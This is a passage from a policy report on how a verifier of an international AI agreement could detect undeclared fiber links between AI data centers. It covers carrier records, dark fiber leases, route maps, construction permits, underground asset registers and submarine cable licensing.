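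The companies disputed the results. Bell Atlantic (1999) said that the auditors had ignored evidence that the missing equipment existed, and the FCC's own commissioners disagreed about how accurate the audits were. Lightwave's *Appropriations bill quashes FCC audit of incumbents' central-office records* (1999) reported that in August 1999 the House of Representatives voted 217 to 210 for a spending bill that would suspend the accounting rules behind the audits. The equipment was supposed to be in known buildings owned by the audited companies. A verifier tracing fiber strands across several states would have a harder job, and would need the parties to agree in advance on what counts as a discrepancy.

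The Bell audits found equipment that was in the books but apparently not in the buildings, which may have inflated the prices customers paid. A verifier is more concerned about the opposite error, strands that are in use but missing from the books. To find these strands, an auditor has to start with the cable, pick out strands that are carrying light, and then look for them in the records.

Falsifying records would be easiest for a developer that controls both the records and the fiber. If an independent carrier owns the fiber, it would have to cooperate and still keep accurate records to run its network. Repair crews and billing staff would use the accurate records, so several people could notice that the verifier had been given different ones.

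Comparing two firms' records makes falsification harder still. Invoices are best suited to this because one company's payment should match the other's income, and financial auditors already check for this. Strand assignments can be compared with the customer's lease and the splicing contractor's work orders. Equipment configuration is least suitable, since usually only the company that runs the equipment has it. Some arrangements, such as two carriers trading strands, may produce no invoices, though both carriers should still have a contract.

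These comparisons are reliable only to the extent that the firms are independent. American carriers compete with one another and have many customers besides AI developers, so companies with different interests would have to cooperate to falsify a record. In China, the ministry could probably assemble a more complete picture than the FCC, but if the government wanted to hide a link, it could direct both the carrier and the regulator. A foreign verifier would then need evidence beyond the carriers' records, even if all the Chinese firms' records agreed.

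## Dark fiber leases and commercial maps of fiber routes

When a developer leases dark fiber from a carrier, the lease is often the best evidence of a link between sites. It names both companies and the fiber's endpoints, and it exists even if the link requires no new trenching. But most of these leases are confidential, so outsiders usually learn only what one of the companies advertises or has to file.

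### How a dark fiber lease works

To connect the two sites 1,100 km apart that need two fiber pairs to train a one-trillion-parameter model, the developer leases four strands between a panel in one building and a panel in the other. The carrier supplies, tests and repairs the fiber. The developer installs its own equipment at both ends and usually rents space and power for amplifiers along the way. Qwest, which was building a national network in the 1990s, divided responsibilities this way in a contract with the telephone company GTE. GTE received the use of 24 strands and a shared right to the conduit, but no electronic or optical equipment.

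Under an ordinary lease, the developer pays rent, often monthly. Under an indefeasible right of use (IRU), it pays most of the price at the start, commonly for about 20 years of use, and then a regular maintenance charge. "Indefeasible" means the carrier can't simply take the strands back, so the developer can plan around them almost as if it owned them. Because IRUs last so long, a verifier has to ask for every contract still in force, not just recent ones.

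A lease can also show the two ends of a long link, which may appear in the carriers' technical records only as separate segments. FiberLight's *Attachment D Dark Fiber Lease and Colocation Product Rider* (2023), a set of standard terms from an American carrier, lets the company lease any part of a route from other owners instead of building it, but the customer still has one contract with one pair of endpoints. The terms also leave the exact route to FiberLight's "absolute discretion", so such a lease is better evidence of which places are connected than of where the cable runs.

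### What becomes public

Companies listed on American stock exchanges have to file their most important contracts with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), but they can black out sensitive terms. For example, the public copy of Level 3 and Teligent's *Agreement* (2000), under which Teligent took fiber in several cities, names both companies but leaves the number of strands blank. The full text went to the SEC separately. Since 2019, companies have been able to redact such details without sending the SEC a complete copy, although its staff can still ask for one.

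The contract's confidentiality clause covers customer lists, equipment locations, and network configurations and capacities. The press release also needed both companies' approval. But the clause exempts information that a law or regulation requires a company to disclose. If a country wrote its AI agreement into domestic law, a carrier with a similar contract could hand over the details without breaking the contract. Either company could transfer the contract to a subsidiary without the other's consent, but only with written notice, so the carrier should know if a different company takes over the strands.

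Large companies rarely have to file a fiber contract, because it is too small a part of their business. Lawsuits over price or repairs sometimes make one public, though the parties can ask the judge to seal it. Bankruptcies can reveal more, since an American carrier in bankruptcy has to list its unexpired contracts and the other party to each. Some cities, universities and state transport departments lease out spare strands, and a public records request may produce the whole contract, including the route and price. A verifier can't count on any of these sources being available for the route it cares about.

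### Three deals from 2026

Verizon (2026) told investors on a July earnings call that Google had agreed to pay more than $1 billion to use Verizon's dark fiber to connect its data centers. Verizon's written release of the same results mentions neither Google nor the deal. Converge Digest's *Verizon Positions AI Connect as New Growth Engine* (2026) adds that the contract covers several routes and that Verizon's dark fiber customers can install their own optical systems.

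It is hard to tell from the price how much new route the deal involves. At Epoch AI's figures for burying cable, $1 billion would pay for roughly 10,000 miles, but if Google is taking strands that are already in the ground, it may not pay for any. In Fierce Network's *Verizon touts $1B deal with Google to connect AI data centers* (2026), one analyst asks whether Verizon is building something or reselling existing capacity, and another complains that the length of Verizon's AI contracts is unknown. Knowing the supplier hardly narrows the search, because Verizon has more than 500,000 route miles of fiber, according to Lightwave's *Verizon takes on $1B dark fiber data center deal with Google*.

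Zayo, another large American carrier, disclosed much more about where it was building. In April, it announced 8,000 route miles of construction for an unnamed AI customer and listed the cities on each route. Six new routes, including Denver–Chicago and Atlanta–Ashburn, made up 3,000 miles. The other 5,000 were overbuilds, which add cable along routes that Zayo already has. Zayo put the total at 15 million fiber miles, an average of about 1,875 strands per route mile.

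Zayo named Nvidia as the customer in August, almost four months later. The "more than 8,000 miles of new long-haul fiber" in its announcement does not mean 8,000 miles of new routes. In Fierce Network's *Zayo confirms Nvidia as its new 'monster' customer*, Zayo's chief executive says popular routes will have at least 1,728 strands, with conduit space for many more. Zayo expects to finish the first routes in 2027 and the last by 2030.

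In the same interview, Zayo's chief executive said Nvidia is also leasing strands on eight other long-distance routes that already had enough fiber, so Zayo didn't have to build anything. These leases should worry a verifier more than anything else in the interview, because there would be no trench or construction permit to find. If he hadn't mentioned them, an outsider would have had little reason to suspect them.

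It is unclear how much of the fiber is for Nvidia. Zayo told Casper (2026), in *Zayo, Nvidia Team Up to Expand Fiber for AI Traffic*, that Nvidia would have significant access to the capacity and that other customers could use the rest. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Reportedly Acquires Large US Dark Fiber Network* describes purchases of up to 100 fiber pairs, but the report is unconfirmed and may concern a different deal. A hundred pairs would be about a tenth of the fiber on an average Zayo route in this project and could carry about 5 Pbps, slightly less than the 6 Pbps that each link needs in Epoch AI's 23-site example.

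A verifier also can't tell from Nvidia's name which AI sites will use the strands. Zayo's product chief told Fierce Network that Nvidia wanted enough fiber for other companies as well as itself. If Nvidia passes some of its strands on to the cloud companies that buy its chips, a verifier will need a second set of contracts to find the users.

The third deal involves a much smaller carrier, Light Source Communications, which has about 2,000 route miles. In February, the company's *LSC accelerates AI infrastructure with 500-mile dark fibre route* (2026) announced a line from St. Louis to Tulsa with eight amplifier huts and an unnamed "hyperscale tenant", the industry's term for one of the largest cloud or internet companies. The company later reported a second unnamed tenant in *Hyperscalers Create Demand for Midwest Dark Fiber*. It told Fierce Network that non-disclosure agreements prevent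 it from identifying the tenants.

Light Source told Fierce Network that it never builds without a major customer, so the February announcement was evidence, at least 16 months before the line was due to open, that a very large company wanted strands between those cities. Companies with data centers nearby are candidates. Google, for example, has one at Pryor, outside Tulsa, but that doesn't show that Google is the customer. The line will have at least 864 strands, which could carry about 22 Pbps if fully equipped, but each tenant might have two strands or several hundred.

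| Deal | Customer | Endpoints | Strand count | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verizon and Google | Disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Zayo and Nvidia | Disclosed after almost four months | Cities disclosed for 15 construction routes, but not the data centers | At least 1,728 in total on popular routes; Nvidia's share not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Light Source, St. Louis–Tulsa | Two tenants, neither named | Cities disclosed, but not the tenants' data centers | At least 864 in total; tenants' shares not disclosed | Not disclosed |

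None of the three announcements establishes that two particular AI sites are linked. They are also a biased sample, because these carriers were trying to impress investors or attract more customers. Carriers can just as easily withhold details. Lumen, one of Zayo's main rivals, is building a line from Seattle to Minneapolis with a partner it declined to name to Fierce Network. Public deals can give a verifier leads, but a lack of news is almost no evidence that a link doesn't exist.

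### Commercial maps

Companies such as GeoTel and FiberLocator sell digital maps of fiber routes. Their customers include businesses looking for a connection and developers choosing a data center site. Carriers supply much of the data, and they have good reason to, because a business that sees a cable near its building may order service. A typical map shows the approximate path of each route, the carrier that sells service on it and the buildings that the carrier already reaches.

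The biggest gap in commercial maps is private networks, because a developer with its own network has nothing to sell and so no reason to share a map. Carriers may also simplify the routes they show or leave out recent construction. InterTubes, a 2015 map of long-distance fiber in the United States, had to supplement carriers' maps with public records. There is no good public estimate of how many routes commercial maps miss, so a verifier would have to test a map against known cables before treating a blank area as evidence that no fiber is there.

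Some routes appear more than once because, when one carrier leases strands in another's cable, both may show the route as part of their networks. Casper puts Lumen's network at roughly 350,000 route miles and Zayo's at 224,000. Adding Verizon's 500,000 gives more than a million, but nobody can tell from that total how many miles of separate cable there are.

Even a perfect route map wouldn't show who uses the strands in a cable. Customers share cables, and their names are in the leases and strand assignments. If a developer leased four of the 864 strands between St. Louis and Tulsa, the line on the map would look the same. The map also can't show whether the strands continue into an AI site at each end, because that depends on joints and panels inside buildings.

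The maps are most useful for deciding whom to ask. A verifier interested in two sites can list the carriers with routes between them and request those carriers' leases first. If the maps show no plausible route, an undeclared link would probably require new construction or a cable missing from the maps. The maps alone cannot rule out a link, so both possibilities are worth checking.

### Sean Gorman's map and the security objection

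In the early 2000s, Sean Gorman, a doctoral student at George Mason University, used public information to map American infrastructure, including fiber networks, and look for weak points. None of the material was classified, but officials worried about what an attacker could do with it once Gorman had collected it in one place. Blumenfeld (2003) reported the dispute in the Washington Post article *Dissertation Could Be Security Threat*.

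Rappaport writes in *On the Map* that Gorman assured the Department of Homeland Security that his dissertation could be published without the more sensitive findings, which would go into a separate report. In 2006, Gorman and two professors founded a mapping company, FortiusOne, and the department became one of its main clients.

If a student could assemble a useful map from public sources, a well-funded verifier with legal powers should be able to make a better one. Governments might resist, because a map of places where many cables run together shows a saboteur where one cut would do the most damage. A verifier would also want to mark which strands serve the largest AI sites, which would make its map more useful to an attacker than Gorman's was.

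Gorman told Rappaport that some people wanted to hide any data that revealed weaknesses, while others wanted to fix the weaknesses. Secrecy gives limited protection when much of the information is already public, and owners who know outsiders can see a weak point have more reason to build a second route. But a new long-distance route takes years to build, and publishing a detailed map would help an attacker immediately.

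A verifier could still use the data while keeping it confidential, much as Gorman proposed to keep the sensitive findings in a separate report. But independent researchers could then no longer check the map for mistakes, which are common in carriers' maps and records.

Confidentiality also offers less protection when the verifier is a rival state. The government most interested in checking American links might be the one that American officials most fear would cut them, and a promise not to publish the routes wouldn't stop it from doing so. It would be better to limit what the verifier receives. To decide whether a link exceeds the threshold, the verifier needs to know which two sites the link joins, how many strands it has and whether the path is continuous, but not the coordinates of every trench and hut. The host country could let inspectors read leases and strand assignments on its own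 premises, and reveal the exact route only for a few links chosen for a physical check. The host would still be telling a rival which of its AI sites depend on each other, and some governments may consider even that too much.

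## Construction permits and rights-of-way

Dark fiber leases are usually confidential, but a company that digs a new route needs permission from whoever owns or manages the land, and much of that paperwork is public. Some of it appears years before the cable carries data.

### The paperwork for a new route

A completely new route between the two AI sites, which are 1,100 km apart, would probably follow roads, railroads, pipelines or power lines most of the way, because one agreement with a highway department or railroad can cover a long stretch. To cross farmland, the carrier would have to negotiate with one owner after another. The table gives the usual order of the documents in the United States, though the times are approximate and the steps often overlap.

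| Document | Usual timing | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Right-of-way agreement with a road, rail or utility owner | One to three years before digging | The applicant and a long stretch of the route |
| Application to cross federal land | A year or more before | A map, the construction schedule and the stated purpose |
| Environmental review | Months to years before | The route, the construction method and sometimes the sites of amplifier huts |
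| River-crossing approval | Months before | The exact crossing point and how the cable will get across |
| Local street permit | Weeks to months before | The exact trench, the contractor and often the number of conduits |
| Request to mark buried utilities | A few days before | Where a crew is about to dig |
| As-built drawings | Weeks to months after | Where the crew actually put the conduit |

The earliest documents give the most warning of a new link but can be hard to get. A highway department's right-of-way agreement is normally a public record, while a railroad's is a private contract. A route across Nevada, where federal agencies manage about 80% of the land, would produce far more federal paperwork than a route from Wisconsin to Georgia. But federal agencies exempt many cable projects along existing roads from a full environmental study.

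Street permits are most useful near the AI sites, where they can show which property a conduit enters. The warning they give varies a lot. According to American Action Forum's *Broadband permitting reform*, many local governments issue permits within a few weeks, but others require several permits for the same project and can take more than a year.

Last, just before digging, a crew asks a regional call center to have buried utilities marked, and the center alerts the owners of nearby lines so that they can paint the lines' positions on the ground. Cable owners in Virginia subscribe to a feed of addresses where someone is about to dig, according to *Fiber cut* (Bicknell, 2009), a message to a mailing list for network operators. With the same feed, a verifier could follow a crew along a route almost day by day. Most requests are for small jobs such as fences and water pipes, so the verifier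 would look for a series of requests from one contractor across several counties.

As in New Albany, the paperwork normally doesn't show a route's strand count or name its customers. A permit for one of Zayo's new routes would name Zayo or its contractor, not Nvidia.

### The InterTubes map

*InterTubes*, an internet research paper by Durairajan, Barford and colleagues (2015), is the best test of what such records can reveal. It mapped the long-distance fiber of 20 carriers in the continental United States. It included routes that were at least 30 miles long, connected places of at least 100,000 people, or had fiber from two or more carriers.

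They worked in four steps:

1. They started with nine carriers, including AT&T, Comcast and Verizon, whose published maps gave exact routes. This produced 267 cities, 1,258 links (a link is one carrier's connection between two cities) and 512 conduits.
2. They checked those routes against public records and used the same records to work out which carriers shared a conduit.
3. They added 11 carriers, including Sprint and Cox, whose maps showed which cities were connected but not how. They drew each of these links along the nearest known right-of-way, such as a road or railroad, as a first guess.
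4. They went back to the public records to confirm or correct the guesses.

The finished map has 273 cities, 2,411 links and 542 conduits. Of the conduits, 486 (90%) had at least two of the 20 carriers, and 12 had more than 17.

Many of the useful records came from projects run by someone other than the cable's owner. Plans for a parkway near Orlando, Florida, showed Comcast's cable because it shared the right-of-way with other utilities. A city council update in Urbana, Illinois, included photographs of Comcast's and AT&T's fiber. A verifier should check records of later road and utility work along a suspected route, as well as any permits for the cable itself.

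To find an unpublished route between two cities, Durairajan and colleagues typically searched for the cities' names together with those of several carriers. Sprint's map showed a link between Los Angeles and San Francisco but not its path. A search found a government filing showing that Sprint shared a route between those cities with AT&T and others. For Cox's link between Gainesville and Ocala, Florida, they found a lease showing that Cox used Level 3's fiber. They already had Level 3's exact route, so they could map Cox's link to it. Only a few rights-of-way usually connect any two cities, so they could sometimes identify the route by ruling out the others.

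The 11 carriers without exact maps used 347 conduits, all but 30 of which were already on the map. This suggests that one company's fiber usually lies where other companies' fiber does, which is encouraging for a verifier. But the searches were designed to find carriers that shared a route, so they would have been much worse at finding a conduit with a single private owner.

Durairajan and colleagues reviewed hundreds of documents but say their map is still incomplete. It covers 20 carriers, at a time when the internet had more than 40,000 separately run networks. The commercial maps they examined didn't fill the gap. These typically covered five to seven national carriers and looked much like their own map, which suggested to them that all the mapmakers were using the same evidence. Two maps that agree may therefore not give a verifier two independent sources.

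InterTubes also did not test the hardest part of a verifier's job, which is finding a link that nobody has announced, and it gives no estimate of how often such a search would succeed. For every link, Durairajan and colleagues started with a carrier that had announced it, then used records to find where it ran. A verifier would know the locations of the two AI sites but not whether a link existed between them or who had built it.

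### Later checks and newer data

Bozkurt, Aqeel and colleagues (2018), in *Dissecting Latency in the Internet's Fiber Infrastructure*, found large gaps in the InterTubes data. The paths of 31 conduits were unknown. These were only 6% of the conduits, but they were all long and made up at least a third of the map's total conduit length. For eight of the 20 carriers, the conduits listed under the carrier's name didn't form a connected network, so some were probably missing or listed only under other carriers.

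Bozkurt and colleagues also compared the map's conduit lengths with figures from four working networks. Many were close, but many others differed significantly, partly because some pairs of cities had more than one fiber route between them. Missing a second route is a serious problem for a verifier, since the undeclared link might be on it.

Newer databases include *iGDB* (2022), which automatically collects snapshots of data on cables and internet addresses, so it can stay more current than a map assembled by hand. Its users still have to infer a lot. *The Effect of the Network in Cutting Carbon for Geo-shifted Workloads* (2025) used iGDB to estimate the fiber paths between cloud companies' data centers, on the hypothesis that even companies with their own fiber often share conduits with others. That is reasonable for estimating carbon emissions, but a verifier would be looking for fiber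 in conduits that aren't shared.

### Public registers of buried infrastructure

A complete register of buried conduits would save a verifier most of this work. The United States has no national register, but the European Union and Britain are both building systems that provide part of what a verifier needs.

The European Union's *Gigabit Infrastructure Act* (2024), most of which has applied since November 2025, is meant to help telecom companies use existing ducts instead of building new ones. Owners must provide the location, route, type and current use of their ducts, poles and manholes. The act's definition of physical infrastructure excludes cables, including dark fiber, so the information shows where a cable could run but not whether one is there. Member states can choose to ask how full the ducts are.

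The act's rules on planned construction are more promising. Network operators and public bodies must post the location, type, start date and duration of planned works at least two months before they first apply for a permit. Authorities then normally have four months to decide. If they take all four months, the notice will have been available for about six months before digging starts.

A developer's private route might never appear, because the posting rule applies only to public bodies, utilities, transport companies and providers of public telecom networks. Member states can also exempt small works and critical infrastructure. Only telecom operators have a right to the information, and only for areas where they plan to build. They must keep the duct data confidential. A verifier would need a separate legal right to see any of it.

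The UK's National Underground Asset Register records the cables themselves in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, while Scotland has its own system. *Over 400 asset owners join NUAR's UK map of underground cables* (Jackson, 2026) reports that by September 2026, more than 400 owners had contributed data on 3.2 million km of pipes and cables, over 80% of all known buried infrastructure. Fiber coverage may be lower, because the UK government's *National Underground Asset Register (NUAR)* lists all major gas, electricity and water networks as included but only "a significant proportion" of telecom networks.

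Contributing to the UK's underground asset register is due to become compulsory. The UK government's *National Underground Asset Register tranche 1* (2025) proposes placing this duty on anyone with a legal right or license to put equipment in a street. That should include a developer with a private cable, which the European rules may miss. Each entry would give the equipment's owner, location and type, but not the number of strands or the customers. Owners would update their entries every three months for equipment that poses no danger to diggers, which presumably includes most fiber. A cable that crosses only private land would not have to be registered.

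According to Geovation's *NUAR explained*, access to the National Underground Asset Register in August 2026 was by invitation only, mainly for infrastructure owners, local authorities and their contractors. The 2025 proposals mention limiting some users to an area of 500 by 500 meters at a time. Under that limit, tracing a 300 km route would take roughly 600 queries, and the system would log each one. GDS Geospatial's *Towards a comprehensive National Underground Asset Register, integrated into the existing ecosystem* (2026) sets out plans to let public bodies use the register for all their public functions by April 2028. A British agency checking an AI agreement could then probably use it, but a foreign verifier could not.

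The government also proposed to exempt equipment in certain protected sites and anywhere else a minister considers an exemption necessary for national security. Separately, owners can hide a sensitive line from users, who then see a marked zone and an instruction to contact the owner. A verifier can tell from the zone that something is there, but an exempt cable may not appear in the register at all.

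### Unmapped cables near Washington

Governments probably left sensitive cables off shared maps long before these registers existed. *Metro Dig at Tysons Stirs Underground Intrigue* (Gardner, 2009), a Washington Post article, describes how a construction crew in Tysons Corner, Virginia, a few miles from the CIA, cut a fiber cable in 2000. The crew hadn't known the cable was there. Three black SUVs arrived within moments, and one of the men who got out told the crew they had hit "our line".

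The men didn't say who they were. The developer, Aaron Georgelas, assumed that they worked for the federal government, partly because AT&T repaired the cable the same day and withdrew a $300,000 bill when his company objected, but no agency confirmed this. The Tysons story shows what a developer can encounter when a line is missing from the records, but the British exemptions are firmer evidence that official records can omit lines on purpose.

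Ordinary cables were missing from the maps too. When engineers prepared the same area for a rail line, they searched land records and dug more than 600 test holes, but crews still hit about three dozen buried lines. Most such gaps, like errors in carriers' records, are probably unintentional.

Bicknell, responding to the article, was certain that the men in the SUVs received the feed of digging addresses. He was guessing, but this would explain how they arrived so fast. If he was right, a call center may know about an owner whose cable is on no map. A verifier could ask for the list of subscribers and the areas they watch, though a subscriber could conceal where its cable runs by watching a whole county.

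A cable left off the maps is more likely to be hit by accident, because digging crews don't know to avoid it. According to the British proposals, there are an estimated 60,000 accidental strikes a year on about 4 million km of pipes and cables, or 1.5 for every 100 km. Most of those are presumably in crowded streets, but even at a tenth of that rate, an 1,100 km route would be hit once or twice a year. Each strike would bring a repair crew and questions about why the cable wasn't mapped.

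### Routes that leave little paperwork

In the United States, the records for one long route are scattered over many offices. POTs and PANs' *BEAD Rule Changes for Permitting*, a post on a telecom industry blog, lists separate authorities for state, county, township, municipal, tribal and federal roads, and doubts that state broadband offices know them all. An 1,100 km route might cross two dozen counties. Searching the records is therefore slow, but dozens of officials would have seen part of the plan. That may not be enough to expose it, since the builders of a private line from Chicago to New Jersey kept the project largely secret until shortly before it opened.

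Officials may not recognize the name on a permit application, because developers often apply through subsidiaries with unfamiliar names and a contractor may sign for the whole project. A verifier would do better to search by location first, looking for permits that together cover a continuous route between two AI sites, and then identify who is behind them. On federal land, US law lets the government require a corporate applicant to name its affiliates and every shareholder with at least 3% of its shares.

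Railroads, pipeline companies and electric utilities own or control long corridors, and may need few new permissions to lay cable in them. InterTubes matched one route, from Anaheim, California, to Las Vegas, to a fuel pipeline. Laying cable in these corridors can still leave records, though sometimes years later. InterTubes also used a website about class-action settlements over land next to or under railroad tracks, where Sprint, Qwest and others had installed cable.

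A developer that reuses existing conduit doesn't need most of the permits in the sequence. Governments may also stop requiring some of them. Spalter (2026), who heads the trade association USTelecom, told a congressional subcommittee that permitting was the biggest obstacle to building networks for AI. The European act already exempts some small works from permits. Faster approval needn't hurt a verifier if builders still have to give notice of the route, but if exempt works require no notice, the verifier loses that evidence.

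Durairajan and colleagues say that others could repeat their work in any country with similar source material. Some countries publish almost none, so a foreign verifier there would have to negotiate access to the permit files as part of the agreement, and would need satellite or aerial images of digging to check whether the files were complete.

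## Submarine cable licenses and registries

A fiber link that crosses the sea is much easier to know about than one on land, mainly because there are so few submarine cables that a verifier could learn the name of each one. InterTubes found 542 conduits in the continental United States for just 20 carriers. The FCC's *2022 Circuit Capacity Data For U.S.-International Submarine Cables* lists only 64 cables between the United States and other countries at the end of 2022, 12 of them across the Atlantic.

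Laying a submarine cable is conspicuous. A long cable requires a seabed survey and one of the world's few dozen cable-laying ships. It comes ashore at a landing station, the building where it connects to the land network. Nautical charts then mark its route so that ships don't anchor on it. No international body licenses cables on the high seas, but most countries where cables land require some kind of approval. A cable between two countries therefore normally leaves records with both governments, and either government would need the other's help to hide the cable.

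The trade press had reported the Fastnet cable's owner, landing places and rough capacity about two years before it was due to carry data. Amazon's cloud company, AWS, plans to run the cable from Maryland to County Cork in Ireland. Thompson (2026), an analyst at S&P Global, reported in May that it would enter service in 2028 with a capacity of more than 320 Tbps. A landing station was already under development beside the airport in Ocean City, Maryland, and AWS had applied to build another near Clonakilty.

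### What a US landing license shows

The FCC counted 90 licensed cable systems in August 2025, including some that join two parts of the United States. That month it adopted the first full revision of its rules since 2001. The FCC's *Review of Submarine Cable Landing License Rules and Procedures* (2025) requires an application to name every proposed owner and give its share of each segment of the cable, even if the share is too small for the owner to need a license. The application must also give each segment's length, number of fiber pairs and design capacity, which is roughly what the segment could carry if fully equipped.

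An application to the FCC for a submarine cable license includes the coordinates of the route, the landing stations and the equipment at the cable's ends. Applicants can start with a general description, but they must file the exact locations at least 90 days before construction. The FCC can share the exact locations with other federal agencies, but the public sees only the town or city where the cable lands.

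When the FCC published the rules in October 2025, it delayed many of them indefinitely, including this list of contents. The older rules require similar information in less detail.

A company needs a license if it controls a landing station in the United States, or if it owns at least 5% of the cable and uses the American end. The FCC does not require one from customers that only lease capacity, reasoning that they pose a negligible risk to national security as long as they own no infrastructure and do not install certain kinds of equipment. A verifier of an AI agreement, however, is looking for leased fiber pairs between AI sites.

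Licenses last 25 years, and the records go out of date. The FCC says some licensed cables may never have entered service and some license holders may be insolvent or no longer exist. Listing a cable that doesn't exist is a fairly harmless error for a verifier, because checking a listed cable is easier than finding an unlisted one.

### Cables that need no license

The main exception is for cables that stay close to one country's coast. A cable between two points in the continental United States needs an FCC license only if part of it lies more than 12 nautical miles (22 km) offshore. The same rule applies to cables within Alaska, Hawaii or a single territory. Cables between Hawaii and the mainland always need a license.

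This exception matters because the two sites in the hard case may well be in the same country. The builder would still need permits to cross the shore and the seabed, and would have to hire a ship, so the cable would hardly be a secret. As on land, though, the permits usually reveal little about the fiber pairs or their users. Even for licensed domestic cables, the FCC has not routinely collected capacity figures. The FCC's *Annual Circuit Capacity Reports* (2026) calls this a "critical gap", which a new reporting duty is meant to close.

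SMAP, a domestic cable that the Australian company SUBCO finished landing in January, runs 5,000 km from Perth to Sydney by way of Torquay, near Melbourne. In the United States, a cable that far out to sea would need a license even though both ends are in the same country. Australia's permit system is mainly for cables to other countries, though it also has protection zones off Sydney and Perth where cables are marked on charts and some kinds of fishing and anchoring are banned.

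In Ireland, the main approvals cover building on the shore and using the seabed. AWS's planning application for Fastnet covers the demolition of two buildings and the construction of the landing station, an electricity substation and generators. The application is good evidence of who is landing a cable and where, but not of who will use each fiber pair. *Submarine Cable Capacity, Ownership and Economics*, from the trade publisher SubTel Forum, warns that the American rules are not a template for other countries.

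### Public maps and registers

Commercial registers fill in much of what national records leave out. TeleGeography, a research company, publishes a free map of the world's cables. It has detailed profiles of more than 500 systems, according to the company's *Global Bandwidth Research Executive Summary*, but only paying customers can search the map by owner. SubTel Forum's *Almanac Issue 56* draws on a similar database of landing points, lengths and capacities, compiled from public, commercial and scientific sources.

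These registers are much more complete than commercial maps of fiber on land, because an undersea cable normally has a name, an owner who announces it, and only a few suppliers who could have built it. Like the land maps, the registers are not fully independent of one another. They are most likely to omit military cables and short private ones, but a verifier can be nearly certain of knowing about an ordinary cable that crosses an ocean.

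### Annual capacity reports

License holders and carriers must also tell the FCC how much capacity they hold on cables between the United States and other countries, whether they own it or have it through IRUs or leases from other carriers. The report is due on March 31 and covers capacity held on the previous December 31. A lease that began in January would therefore appear almost 15 months later, and one that began and ended in the same year would not appear.

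Little of this information is public. A company can have its figures treated as confidential by ticking a box, and it needs to justify the request only if someone asks to see them. For 2022, the FCC withheld the capacity of 57 of the 64 cables, including all 12 in the Atlantic. It published the holders' figures only as regional totals.

The totals still allow a rough check. Cable operators used to report the capacity of each cable separately, so the FCC could compare their figures with the capacity holders said they owned. In 2022, the holders' total was 162 Tbps lower, a difference of 3%. The two totals almost matched in the Atlantic that year, but in 2021 the holders had claimed 4.2 Tbps more there than the operators reported, according to the FCC's *2021 Circuit Capacity Data For U.S.-International Submarine Cables*. These discrepancies are small for a regulator studying the market but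 larger than some of the links a verifier would want to find. A leased link included in a company's reported total would not cause a discrepancy at all.

The FCC has dropped the operators' report and plans to collect the same information in the holders' report. It allots three hours of staff time to each filing, enough to process the figures but not to audit them.

A developer that leases a fiber pair does not have to file if it is neither a license holder nor a carrier. The largest developers do file, because their subsidiaries own cables. GU Holdings, a Google subsidiary, filed operator reports for nine of the 64 cables in 2022. Meta files through Edge Cable Holdings.

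Future FCC filings may be more useful for verification. The FCC's *Office of International Affairs Reminds Cable Landing Licensees and Common Carriers* (2026), a notice from February, lists several reporting duties that had been adopted but were not yet in force. Filers would have to report every sale, lease or purchase of a fiber pair or of spectrum (a band of wavelengths on a pair). Each entry would include the cable, the landing points at both ends and the company that manages the pair or spectrum, if that is not the owner. This is close to what a verifier would want, although an AI site may be another 1,000 km over land from the landing point.

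### The equipment at the ends

On a modern cable, customers often install their own submarine line terminal equipment (SLTE), which converts the light in the cable to electrical signals and back. Each fiber needs at least one set. A customer who leases a fiber pair may resell parts of it to others who bring their own SLTE, so one fiber can have many sets, some of them in data centers far inland. The FCC does not know how many companies own or run this equipment, so it ordered a one-time survey in August 2025.

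In June 2026, before carrying out the survey, the FCC decided to license these companies too. The FCC's *Accelerating Submarine Cable Deployment* (2026), a draft of the order, describes terminal equipment as a significant gap in the rules. Greenberg Traurig's *FCC Establishes New Submarine Cable Licensing Requirements, Seeks Comment on Additional Measures* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that most owners and operators get a blanket license and must report their capacity every year. Because the license goes to a whole class of companies at once, a verifier would learn more from the annual reports than from the license.

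The order also offers faster approval to cable applicants who meet ten security standards. One standard requires them to report IRUs, leases and similar arrangements within 60 days of the cable entering service, and annually after that. A verifier with access to these reports would have something close to a customer list, but only for new cables whose owners chose the faster approval process.

The FCC (2026) set September 25 as the date for the new rules to take effect but again delayed many sections indefinitely. INCOMPAS (2026), a trade association, argued in August that the FCC should finish the survey before adopting any further rules and should not make cable owners police the companies whose equipment is attached to their cables. Cable owners are among the few parties who could do this, since they have to know whose equipment is sending light down each fiber pair.

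### MAREA and the needs of training

MAREA, which runs from Virginia to Spain, is a useful example of how much an undersea cable could do for joint training. Microsoft and Meta own it with the cable company Telxius. It has eight fiber pairs and a capacity of about 200 Tbps. The FCC's published figure for 2021 was 178 Tbps, while MainOne's *Submarine Cable 101* (2024) gives 224 Tbps. The table compares 200 Tbps with the earlier training cases, but with the two sites 10,000 km apart.

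| Case | Capacity each way | Share of MAREA |
|---|---|---|
| 23 sites, 72 trillion parameters, exchange in 250 ms | 6 Pbps per link | 30 cables like it |
| Two sites, one trillion parameters, exchange in 250 ms | 80 Tbps | 40%, or four of the eight pairs |
| The same sites, exchange spread over the 5-second step | 3.2 Tbps | 1.6%, or about an eighth of one pair |
| The same sites, one exchange per 100 steps | 32 Gbps | Less than 0.02% |

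No developer could run the first case across the Atlantic today. One link would need almost five times the 1.27 Pbps combined capacity of all 12 Atlantic cables in the 2022 data. It would require many new cables, and everyone in the industry would know about them.

Anyone who could see how the owners divide a cable's fiber pairs would easily notice the second case, because four pairs are a large share of any current cable. Longer routes need more pairs. Thompson reports that in a record trial by Meta and the equipment maker Ciena, on a 16,608 km link from Singapore to California, a pair could carry 18 Tbps in total. That is about a third of what Meta gets from a pair on land. At that capacity, an 80 Tbps link would need five pairs.

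The third case is over the threshold for declaring a link, but nothing about MAREA would look different from outside.

At the end of 2022, companies had not activated two-thirds of the capacity they held on Atlantic cables. This spare capacity came to 677 Tbps, enough for the second case eight times over. Owners can also increase the capacity of old fiber by replacing the equipment at its ends. The reported capacity of Yellow, an Atlantic cable, rose from 320 Gbps in 2007 to 4,420 Gbps in 2014. Later figures are not comparable because the FCC clarified in 2018 that companies should include unlit capacity. The design capacity in a license application can therefore be badly out of date after a decade, which is another reason to base the threshold on fiber pairs.

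### Who uses each pair

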